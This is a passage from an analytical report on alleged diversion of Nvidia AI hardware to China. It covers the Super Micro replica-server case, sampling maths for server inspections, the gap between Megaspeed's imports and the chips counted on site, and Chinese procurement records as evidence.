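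The government has not disclosed what first exposed the scheme. The first lead could have come from a suspicious bank, a warehouse worker, a compliance officer whose hold was overruled, or an intelligence report. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the December BIS inspection, ten months after the spring shipments and around two years after the first alleged sales. The inspections of 2024 and August 2025 therefore did not end the scheme. It is impossible to tell whether the December inspection did without knowing what the officer reported.

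Rybicki, an outside commentator whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, called it "a pretty sophisticated scheme" that Super Micro's compliance function had apparently not detected. That is a little unfair to the staff who held up the shipments. According to prosecutors, they suspected the right customer, but people with more influence in the company overrode or misled them. A seller could reduce this risk by having inspectors report to someone with no responsibility for sales. This would have been hard to enforce at Super Micro because Liaw was both a senior sales executive and a director.

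### How many servers to open

An inspector can usually detect replica servers by opening some of the units and switching them on. The number she needs to check depends on the share that are fake.

Suppose that a share *p* of the units in a hall are replicas and that she chooses units at random. Each unit she opens has a probability of 1 − *p* of being genuine. If she opens *n* units, the probability that all of them are genuine, and that she therefore finds nothing, is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one replica, she needs that probability to be no more than 0.05, which means

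*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If one unit in ten is false, the formula gives 28.4, so she must open 29. The table applies the calculation to a hall of 2,107 units, the number in Sun's message. It also accounts for her never opening the same unit twice, which noticeably changes the result only when very few units are false.

| False units among 2,107 | Share of the hall | Units to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
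|---|---|---|
| 1,054 | 50% | 5 |
| 211 | 10% | 29 |
| 105 | 5% | 58 |
| 21 | 1% | 279 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2,002 |

The number of servers in a hall hardly affects how many an auditor needs to open. If one in ten of 20,000 units were false, she would need to open 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Someone who diverts servers on a large scale has to replace a large share of them, so the upper rows of the table apply to a case like this. If nine in ten of the units in the August audit were replicas, an auditor who opened two at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. At an hour each, opening 29 units would take one technician about four working days, a small expense compared with half a billion dollars of hardware.

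Switching a server on is harder, because a warehouse may not have a suitable power supply. An inspector there might only be able to open the server and look at the boards, which would expose an empty shell but not one filled with dead or obsolete parts. The units in the Super Micro case were non-working physical replicas, and the published accounts do not describe what was inside them.

The 95 per cent figure holds only if every unit is equally likely to be selected. Suppose again that nine in ten are replicas, so that about 211 of the 2,107 are genuine, and that the buyer's staff choose the 29 units to open. They will choose genuine ones, and the inspector's chance of finding a replica will fall from almost 100 per cent to zero. Opening another hundred would not help, because the buyer would have enough genuine units to offer. She would still report that she opened 29 units and found them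 all in order, as she would after a sound inspection that found no replicas.

A buyer can influence which units are inspected without openly choosing them. It can propose which warehouse to visit first, stack some pallets out of reach, or ask for the serial numbers in advance so that it can have the machines "ready". To prevent this, an inspector can draw serial numbers at random from the seller's records, keep them to herself until she arrives, and ask to see those machines at once. If the buyer cannot produce one, that is itself a finding. She still has to open the machines it does produce, because the serial number on a sticker may be false.

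Advance notice also defeats the method. A buyer that has three weeks to prepare and knows the inspector will want to see 30 working servers needs to borrow only 30. A surprise check of a few servers can therefore be more useful than a scheduled count of all of them, but BIS cannot easily make surprise visits in countries where it must ask the government first.

Random selection also doesn't protect against a dishonest auditor, who can report any sample he likes. In the 2024 audit, the alleged weakness was the auditor. Photographs of the opened server cases, with the time and place recorded, would let a colleague in another office review the auditor's work.

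Even a sound sample shows only what was there on the day of the inspection. An inspector who opened all 27 Earthmade servers when they arrived in Malaysia would have found them genuine and in the right country. The visits that American and Singaporean officials made to Megaspeed have the same limit, though the count there can be compared with a separate figure from import records.

### Where the case stands

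Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The charges announced in March had three counts, so prosecutors must have added the obstruction count later. He pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). It is not public whether the agreement requires him to testify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027. Courts often wait that long when a defendant is helping prosecutors with another trial, but the date alone doesn't prove that he is.

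In his plea, Sun admitted joining a conspiracy to send controlled servers to China and to obstruct justice. The plea does not establish the number of replicas, the $2.5 billion total or what Liaw knew, and prosecutors cannot use it to prove anyone else's guilt.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. The court had set his trial for 2 November 2026. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, published after 13 November, still described the allegations as not established in court, so the trial had not finished and may not have started. Chang has not appeared in court, and US authorities regard him as a fugitive.

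Bloomberg has identified Company-1 as a Thai company and Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, as an alleged customer for the servers. Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. The Justice Department's announcement names neither company and refers only to customers in China. If Bloomberg is right, this is a rare case in which the public knows the end user's name, but the identification rests on weaker evidence than the account of the warehouses. Nobody has published a record, such as a delivery note or a serial number read from a machine in an Alibaba data centre, that links a particular Company-1 server to Alibaba.

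Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the three men had deceived the company, which has since cut ties with them. Two independent directors began an inquiry with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. In August, Gerut (2026) reported that they had found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme.

Super Micro had examined its export compliance once before, while the scheme was allegedly under way. In 2024 its auditor, EY, raised concerns about management's integrity and then resigned, and the board set up a special committee. According to *Super Micro's export control issues* (Usvyatsky, 2026), the committee's work on exports included reviewing 11 transactions that EY had flagged, along with a short seller's allegations, and collecting emails and documents from 34 people. The committee saw no evidence that anyone at the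 company had tried to get round export controls or knew that products might go to forbidden users, and it concluded that the compliance programme appeared reasonable.

The committee was looking mainly for sales to Russia, as Usvyatsky points out, so its failure to find a Chinese diversion is less damning than it seems. Its sample has a milder form of the problem with the buyer's 29 servers, because EY's concerns determined which transactions the committee examined. Reviewing eleven sales that EY found suspicious is a good way to look for the problem EY had in mind, but it cannot support a general statement that nobody knew of any diversion. The company published that statement in December 2024, at about the time of the "friendly" audit.

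The 2026 inquiry started from the indictment, so the investigators knew which customer to examine. Its published conclusion covers only people who were still in senior management that August, and Liaw had left the board in March. The conclusion addresses what those managers knew, not whether they should have asked how a customer that spent $99.7 million in one fiscal year could use more than $500 million of servers in a few weeks.

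## Import records against counted chips in the Megaspeed case

Reporters can often buy customs records of a company's imports and compare them with someone else's count of what is on its premises, even though they have no right to enter a buyer's warehouse and no copy of the seller's shipping list. Bloomberg did this in December 2025 with Megaspeed International, the Singaporean neocloud under criminal investigation in the United States. It found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than Nvidia's staff had seen in Megaspeed's data centres.

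Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company that split it off in 2023. According to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong bought it through a shell company that November, and Nvidia made it an official cloud partner four days later. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Within two years it had imported Nvidia hardware worth about 800 times that amount and become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

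US investigators want to know whether Megaspeed sent chips to China and whether it is in practice a Chinese company. Counting chips can help answer only the first question. If Megaspeed is in practice Chinese, it needed a licence for its purchases from November 2023 onwards, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

### How the subtraction works

Companies such as ImportGenius, Big Trade Data and Sayari collect customs records from many countries and sell access to them. An entry usually gives the date, the importer, the foreign supplier, a description of the goods, the quantity and the declared value. National statistics don't name buyers. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs (graphics processors, the family that includes Nvidia's accelerators) in the first four months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025), but that total doesn't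 show how much any one company bought.

The records cover only some borders. Providers sell company-level data for Malaysia and Indonesia, and C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also traced GPU shipments through Vietnam and India. The United States releases manifests for sea cargo but not air cargo, and most AI servers travel by air. Company-level records for Singapore, Taiwan and mainland China are generally not on sale. If a server goes from California through Singapore to Johor and then to Shenzhen, an outsider can usually see only its arrival in Johor and, if someone declared it honestly, its departure.

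The analyst adds up the units a buyer imported and subtracts every unit that someone can account for:

*U* = *I* − *S* − *W* − *R*

Here *I* is the number of chips imported, *S* the number seen in data centres, *W* the number in warehouses, and *R* the number that the company openly sent elsewhere or returned. The remainder, *U*, is the number of chips whose location nobody has established. It includes any diverted chips and any errors in the other four numbers.

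*I* can be too high or too low. An analyst may count a baseboard twice if it arrives separately and someone in the country builds it into a server. A server that enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia appears in both countries' import records. Vague descriptions such as "computer parts" lower the total, as do shipments to a subsidiary the analyst doesn't know about. Megaspeed had seven overseas subsidiaries in 2024, three of them in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *马来西亚否认已为Megaspeed开脱，正在调查芯片非法再出口问题*.

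Customs entries may also count boxes or racks, so the analyst has to convert them into chips. Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, which Reuters obtained, contain an example of the problem. Boursorama's *Les contrats de Megaspeed dans le domaine de l'informatique appliquée à l'IA* lists a July 2025 order by Speedmatrix, the company's Malaysian subsidiary, for 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 chips, at $804 million. If each module were a server with eight accelerators, each chip would cost more than $400,000. Nvidia also sells the GB300 in racks of 72, which gives a believable price of about $44,800 per chip. Assuming eight chips per module would give a count of 1,992 chips instead of 17,928.

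The same documents give prices for older models, which can be used to check other totals. The supplier in each case was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server company on the US trade blacklist. The chip counts below assume eight accelerators per server and 72 per rack.

| Speedmatrix order | Price | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,896 | $30,600 |
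| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 17,984 | $30,400 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,704 | $30,400 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,544 | $30,400 |
| 249 GB300 racks | $804 million | 17,928 | $44,800 |

These five orders total about 70,000 chips and $2.4 billion. They are contract approvals, and Reuters could not confirm which of them the companies carried out.

### The 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not see

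Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data (Cryptopolitan, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, 2025). Bloomberg compared this with the Megaspeed servers and racks that Nvidia had catalogued on its visits, which were equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs, as quoted in a footnote to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

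The two numbers differ by 50,000, but Nvidia did not report a shortfall of that size. It supplied only the lower number, and the higher one came from customs records it had not compiled. Both numbers are rounded. Bloomberg's import total runs to November 2025, while Nvidia's count depends on which sites its staff had visited and when.

Customs errors alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because more than a third of the 136,000 chips would have to be duplicates or other mistakes. Chips in storage are a more likely explanation. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number of chips stored matched the number unaccounted for. So *W* may be anything up to 50,000, and nobody outside Nvidia and Megaspeed can narrow it down. Epoch AI lists 50,000 diverted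 or missing chips for Megaspeed in its table of alleged cases, although its model allows for anywhere from none to 50,000 having reached China. Megaspeed accounts for about 39 per cent of the computing power in that table, so the total for all known cases depends heavily on these unexplained chips.

Most of the unseen chips were probably Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, which includes the B200, B300 and GB300. Bloomberg found that Blackwells made up more than half of the imports, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand in the data centres. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older ones, too few for Nvidia to have seen about 80,000 of them. If it refers to value, the figures are consistent. At $44,800 each, $2.3 billion buys about 51,000 Blackwells, which leaves about 85,000 older chips. Nvidia would then have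 found nearly all the older chips and very few of the Blackwells. This estimate relies on the price from one order, but it makes random counting errors a less likely explanation, since they would affect old and new models alike.

Any unused Blackwells may well be chips that Megaspeed hurried to buy before it had anywhere to run them. According to Bloomberg, it made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. In servers of eight, 50,000 B200s would need up to about 90 megawatts before cooling. An internal entry from May 2025, described by Boursorama, records an agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia over seven years. Another concerns the installation of 85 racks of GB200s, also Blackwells, in Bangkok in April 2025. If those racks had entered through Malaysia and then moved on to Thailand, they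 would account for about 6,100 of the missing chips.

The timing weakens this explanation. Most of the Blackwells had reached Southeast Asia more than six months before Bloomberg published, so they should have been in a hall or a warehouse when Nvidia visited that autumn. Nvidia could have settled the matter by publishing the warehouse count.

The count of 86,000 also soon went out of date. Bridge Data Centres, which ran Megaspeed's largest site by far, told its lenders in February 2026 that another company, Zenlayer, had taken over all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). At 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, that could power about 54,000 chips. Bridge gave its lenders no reason for the change, and Nvidia would not say whether it knew of it. The servers may have moved to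 another hall, gone into storage, or stayed in place under a new tenant. Without a new visit, the count shows only where the chips were in autumn 2025.

### One set of imports and several totals

Other news organisations have published totals for Megaspeed that look like independent confirmation of Bloomberg's but attach similar sums to different periods and companies.

| Publisher | Total | Period | Importer named | Number of chips |
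|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, October 2025 | Nearly $2 billion | June 2024 to June 2025 | Speedmatrix | Not given |
| Bloomberg, December 2025 | At least $4.6 billion | 2023 to November 2025 | Megaspeed | 136,000 |
| C4ADS, September 2026 | $4.6 billion | 2022 to 2025 | Megaspeed | Not given |
| New York Times, November 2026 | $4.8 billion | June 2024 to February 2026 | Megaspeed | Not given |
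| Financial Times, late 2026 | $4.6 billion | December 2024 to December 2025 | Speedmatrix | Not given |
| The Information, November 2026 | $7.5 billion | From 2023 | Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Shanghai Century Litong | 240,000 |

C4ADS took its figure from Bloomberg and the New York Times, so the figure is not new evidence. Its starting year is also too early, because Megaspeed did not exist under that name in 2022.

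The Financial Times found in ImportGenius data that Speedmatrix alone had imported $4.6 billion of hardware from one American server maker in thirteen months, according to NDTV. That is hard to reconcile with the New York Times' reporting, which also used ImportGenius. ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a copy of the newspaper's first report, says that Megaspeed received its first billion dollars' worth of hardware within about three months of June 2024, before the Financial Times' period begins. Together the two sums come to $5.6 billion by December 2025, but the New York Times later counted only $4.8 billion up to February 2026. The Financial Times may have included hardware other than Nvidia's, or a summary may have changed the dates. In either case, the two versions of $4.6 billion probably overlap almost entirely, so adding them would be a mistake.

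Bloomberg's timing is also hard to reconcile with the first New York Times total. If Megaspeed made most of its $4.6 billion of purchases in six weeks, it bought more than $2.3 billion of hardware that spring, but the Times found nearly $2 billion for the whole year to June. Chips ordered in spring and delivered later could explain part of the difference, and Bloomberg also counted Indonesia. In addition, the two newsrooms bought data from different providers, whose copies of Malaysia's records may not be equally complete.

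The largest published total comes from The Information, which, according to Mint, estimated that at least 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, had gone to China since 2023. The estimate comes to $7.5 billion, made up of $4.6 billion of imports through Megaspeed, $2 billion through Speedmatrix, and, by subtraction, about $900 million of purchases by Shanghai Century Litong. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, allegedly helped Century Litong obtain chips, and her sister ultimately controlled its founding shareholder.

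Bloomberg's $4.6 billion very likely already includes the $2 billion, because Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia went to Speedmatrix. The $2 billion also matches what the New York Times had found for Speedmatrix up to June 2025. Without the apparent duplicate, The Information's total falls to $5.5 billion and about 176,000 chips.

Checking the price per chip would not detect double counting, because counting a shipment twice doubles both the money and the chips. Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 chips gives $31,250 each, close to the $30,400 that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for H100s and H200s. Bloomberg's total comes to $33,800 per chip, which is reasonable for a mix of older models and Blackwells. For the totals reported without a chip count, prices of $30,400 to $44,800 per chip imply roughly 45,000 to 66,000 chips for the first New York Times figure, 107,000 to 158,000 for the second, and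 103,000 to 151,000 for the Financial Times figure.

The test raises a question about The Information's mix of models. If the publication's total includes Bloomberg's 136,000 chips at $33,800 each, the other 104,000 cost only $27,900 each, less than any H100 order in the table of Speedmatrix purchases. The Information may have converted dollars into chips at a typical H100 price instead of counting units. That would also explain why it describes the chips as mostly H100s and H200s even though Bloomberg found many Blackwells.

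The Information's claim that the chips went to China is a larger problem. Nvidia saw 86,000 chips in Southeast Asia in 2025, so those had not reached China by then. The 50,000 unseen chips and about 29,000 for Century Litong would bring the number whose location was unclear at the end of 2025 to roughly 79,000. More may have left since then, but the total of 240,000 includes purchases that nobody has traced beyond Malaysia or Indonesia.

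Reuters' documents contain an even larger sum, $13.3 billion, spread over 110 contract entries from 2024 and 2025. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, the total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and the documents don't show any hardware reaching China. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba provided some of the money by paying in advance for computing capacity. Those deposits may partly explain how Megaspeed bought so many chips with so little cash.

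### Boxes, refusals and empty racks

In September 2024, more than a year before Bloomberg's calculation, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia because the agency was suspicious of how many chips the company was buying. The New York Times based its account of the visit, relayed in Arabic by *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, on three people familiar with the inspection. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and officials worried that Megaspeed would ship it elsewhere after the visit. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

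By then Megaspeed had received about $1 billion of hardware, all within the previous three or four months, so some unopened boxes were to be expected. A second visit a few months later would have shown whether the company had installed them. It is unclear whether BIS made one before June 2025.

According to the same account, American officials told Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia about their concerns after the 2024 visit. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025. Both accounts could be true if the officials told a different Singaporean agency, but one may be wrong.

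Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that data centres often kept computers with Nvidia chips boxed for weeks or months, and that Nvidia came to feel that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, responded by putting Megaspeed on the company's no-sell list in June 2025. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia*, a Malay-language report on the same hearing, reports that Huang said he learned of the listing only later.

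BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed the same month and questioned Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time, according to Outlook India. Singapore's home affairs ministry calls the visit a shipment verification check. Megaspeed's servers were in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Singaporean police have no powers, so the check probably dealt more with documents and interviews than with hardware. The two governments have not published the findings.

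Nvidia did not disclose the listing until November 2026, seventeen months later, and its public statements in the meantime gave no hint that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. In October 2025 a spokesman said that Nvidia employees had visited that week, found no evidence of diversion and confirmed that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". In mid-November Nvidia said that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them, Cryptopolitan reports. Later visits may have covered boxes that Megaspeed had earlier kept closed.

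Jensen Huang has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, which matters because of what he might have known about Megaspeed. Nvidia told the New York Times that she was a sales executive at the company, but his own schedule called her its "chairwoman". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that the schedule included a dinner with Megaspeed executives in Beijing on 16 July 2025, about a month after the listing. It is unclear whether he attended. The dinner is consistent with his testimony that he hadn't yet heard of the ban. If that is true, he was due to meet a customer that Nvidia's lawyers had cut off.

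Deliveries continued after the listing. The New York Times found in shipping records that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware, most of it described as containing Blackwells, had reached Speedmatrix between October 2025 and February 2026. The Business Times cited a Sayari entry for GPU baseboards that arrived on 18 November 2025, within that period. The total is close to Speedmatrix's $804 million order for GB300 racks, which Megaspeed's documents date to July 2025. If these are the same goods, Megaspeed approved the order after Nvidia had decided not to supply it.

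Nvidia told the Financial Times that it refuses a server maker's sale "if one of our OEM customers identifies the company". That condition may explain how the hardware got through, because it isn't met when a server maker does not name Speedmatrix. Nvidia has also argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If Megaspeed was genuinely Singaporean, no US licence rule barred the deliveries and the block was voluntary. Nvidia has not explained to the New York Times why the shipments continued.

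These deliveries also contradict an earlier inference drawn from a lack of import records. An October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by Senator Cotton's office, stated that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia once Singapore and Malaysia cracked down that summer. Hardware began arriving again in October. Buyers of customs data receive the records with a delay, so an apparent halt may mean only that the latest entries are missing.

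In early 2026 Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks but no GPUs, and the racks appeared never to have been unpacked or used, an unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official's account suggests that no GPUs had been installed, whereas NDTV describes the racks as "stripped" of their GPUs, which implies that someone had removed them. ImportGenius records examined by Reuters list H100s and related components among the subsidiary's imports from 2024 to 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026).

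This is a smaller version of Bloomberg's mismatch, since the imports were recorded but police found no GPUs. However, the subsidiary used an office in Jakarta and rented data-centre space in an industrial estate outside the city, and the reports don't make clear which of them police searched. Finding no GPUs in an office would prove little. Investigators would need a list of every Indonesian site and a count from each.

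The same official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had then travelled to China, possibly by private jet. Reuters reported the allegation without confirming it. At 100 kilograms a server, 50,000 chips in eight-chip servers would weigh at least 625 tonnes. A large business jet can carry about three tonnes, so moving them would take more than 200 flights. Smugglers could have taken the boards out of the servers to save weight, or moved a smaller number this way, but private jets are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

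### The replies

Megaspeed denied wrongdoing on 23 December 2025, shortly after Bloomberg's article. Its statement, which NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* quotes at length, said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected the company over the previous six months and confirmed there was no evidence of illicit chip transfers. The statement did not say how many chips the company owned or where they were.

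Of the three inspectors, only Nvidia has supported Megaspeed's account, and it kept the company on its no-sell list while doing so. The US government has since opened a criminal investigation and, on 23 November 2026, put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist over the risk of diversion. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that any visits to their data centres were part of its routine monitoring, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

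On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to make a complete inventory of its GPUs and verify its export-control compliance, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. A full inventory would supply the missing value of *W* and bring *S* up to date, but the result is not public. Because Megaspeed is paying for the work, outsiders would need serial numbers to check against the suppliers' records before they could trust the total.

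Jensen Huang told senators that an Nvidia team had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and returned without evidence supporting the allegations, but that it was too early to reach a conclusion. Both statements can be true, because a team can honestly report finding nothing without having opened every box. According to the New York Times, about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance. That limits the number of sites where the company can count chips.

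Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said on 10 November 2026 that his ministry had received no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law, according to The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026). He did not say that the hardware was still in the country. Most of the Blackwells that Bloomberg counted arrived before Malaysia's July 2025 rule on onward shipments, so any that left promptly with accurate papers may have broken no Malaysian law.

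Three days later the ministry said it was working with Malaysian customs to establish whether any of the chips had left, but it announced no finding. Customs officials have Malaysia's export declarations, which could show whether Speedmatrix had openly shipped servers to its Thai or Indonesian sister companies. Searching the declarations for "server" would miss consignments like the 30 servers that officers found at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026, labelled "electronic components".

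Commerce agents stopped their inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted them, the New York Times reported, and the case then moved to the Justice Department. TNW said in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports* that it had not independently verified the account. In a joint statement, the two departments described the move as an ordinary transfer of the lead role after the on-site check. Prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed.

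### What would prove an export

Bloomberg did not claim that the gap proved smuggling, and Thairath's summary says Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers. But according to customs records, Megaspeed had imported far more chips than Nvidia could locate in Megaspeed's data centres. If the uncounted chips were in Malaysian warehouses, someone could show them to an inspector, so that explanation becomes weaker the longer nobody does.

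Investigators with access to company files could check the gap between imported and counted chips machine by machine. Aivres supplied most of the hardware, so its sales records should list the serial numbers of most of the servers. An inspector could take the list to every Megaspeed site and find out which machines were missing, instead of subtracting one rounded total from another. Malaysian customs could then look for those machines in export declarations. A missing machine would not necessarily have gone to China, because it could be in Thailand, in a repair centre or with another buyer in Malaysia.

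Evidence from the destination can settle that point for individual machines. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai company had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a $14 million loan. Reporters took the rack's serial number from Chinese regulatory filings and traced it through a public warranty database to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). Gigabyte said on 30 November that restricted equipment found in Shanghai had gone to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, HeadTopics' *Megaspeedの133億ドル契約、米中AI規制の抜け道と規制当局の対応* reports.

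The rack holds 72 chips, about 0.14 per cent of the 50,000, but its location is much better established than that of any chip in Bloomberg's gap. Even so, the evidence does not connect the rack with Megaspeed. The Shanghai data centres had links to Alice Huang, but Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia hardware to them, and the accounts of Gigabyte's statement do not name the Malaysian customer.

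## Chinese procurement notices, invoices and market reports

Thubron reports in *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips* that buying or selling a restricted Nvidia chip is not illegal in China. Buyers there have therefore had little reason to keep such purchases out of ordinary paperwork. Universities and army units publish tenders, companies issue tax invoices, and borrowers describe their servers to lenders, as the owner of the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai did. Outside observers can collect these records and work backwards towards the sale abroad. People at this end of the chain also have less reason to lie about the hardware, because the end user wants the right machine and the lender wants to know what it can seize.

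### What each record can establish

These records vary widely in strength as evidence. A university that asks for H100s may never get them, while a serial number in a loan filing can lead to a specific server.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | A buyer wants a named chip | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract award | A supplier has promised the chip at a price | Whether the supplier delivered, and from what stock |
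| Sales contract | Two parties agreed on a sale | Whether the seller ever had the goods |
| Tax invoice | A seller recorded a sale | Who supplied the seller, and when the goods entered China |
| Loan filing | A borrower pledged a described machine | Whether the description is true, and how the machine arrived |
| Serial number matched to a known foreign sale | A machine sold abroad has reached a Chinese company | The route and the companies in between |

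Weak evidence, such as procurement records, is far more common than strong evidence, such as traces by serial number. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, had more than 3,800 procurement records to study, while the best-known trace by serial number links 22 servers to a buyer in Singapore.

### Tenders and awards

McFaul and Bresnick, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, reviewed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published between 2023 and 2026. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they report finding hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents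 how much American hardware the PLA uses. Many of the notices also require domestic technology.

WireScreen's study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), has the same limit. It traced 374 companies through military and government records that included requests for A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s. Procurement records usually stop before delivery, so it is safer to read the study as evidence of attempts to buy, as The Wire China does in *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Costello's title implies that the military obtained the chips. The records also start in 2019, three years before the first controls on these chips, so some of the purchases may have been lawful.

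An award is better evidence than a statement of intent because it names a supplier. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes an award from 9 April 2024, in which a Guangdong research institute gave a Shenzhen company a contract for ten H100s. The paper's examples from the logistics department of China's Central Military Commission are only statements of intent. In one, from January 2025, the department sought a server with eight H100s and asked for "genuine licensed products". The phrase was probably meant to rule out counterfeits rather than to require US licences, which Washington was very unlikely to grant for the Chinese military.

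Delivery terms can hint at where the goods are. In July 2024 Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded a contract for H800 cards that required delivery within ten working days of signing. A supplier that agrees to such a deadline probably has the cards in China already or knows someone who does. But Nvidia sold the H800 lawfully in China until late 2023, so the cards may have been old stock.

The largest chip counts come from construction plans. In July 2025 Bloomberg counted more than 115,000 H100s and H200s in investment documents, tenders and filings for 39 planned data centres, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Completing them all would take more than 14,000 servers. About 80,500 of the chips were for a single state-owned site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Local officials were offering cheap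 electricity and financial incentives to attract investors, which gave developers good reason to announce large projects. The count therefore measures what developers told officials they wanted to build.

C4ADS, the Washington nonprofit that also studied Megaspeed's ownership, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. It counted only chips that the documents explicitly named. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

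Even this small count may include chips that buyers had requested but not yet contracted to buy. C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives four examples. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University's tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards had not yet led to an award. The other two entries, for networking equipment and a facial recognition server, name no accelerator. C4ADS clearly labels the tender but does not explain whether its twelve chips are among the 56.

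In an earlier project, C4ADS (2024) went through more than 100,000 procurement documents with the New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the buyers were on the US trade blacklist for supporting China's military modernisation. The low yield suggests that such searches take a lot of work, though most of the documents presumably had nothing to do with AI.

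### Invoices and sales contracts

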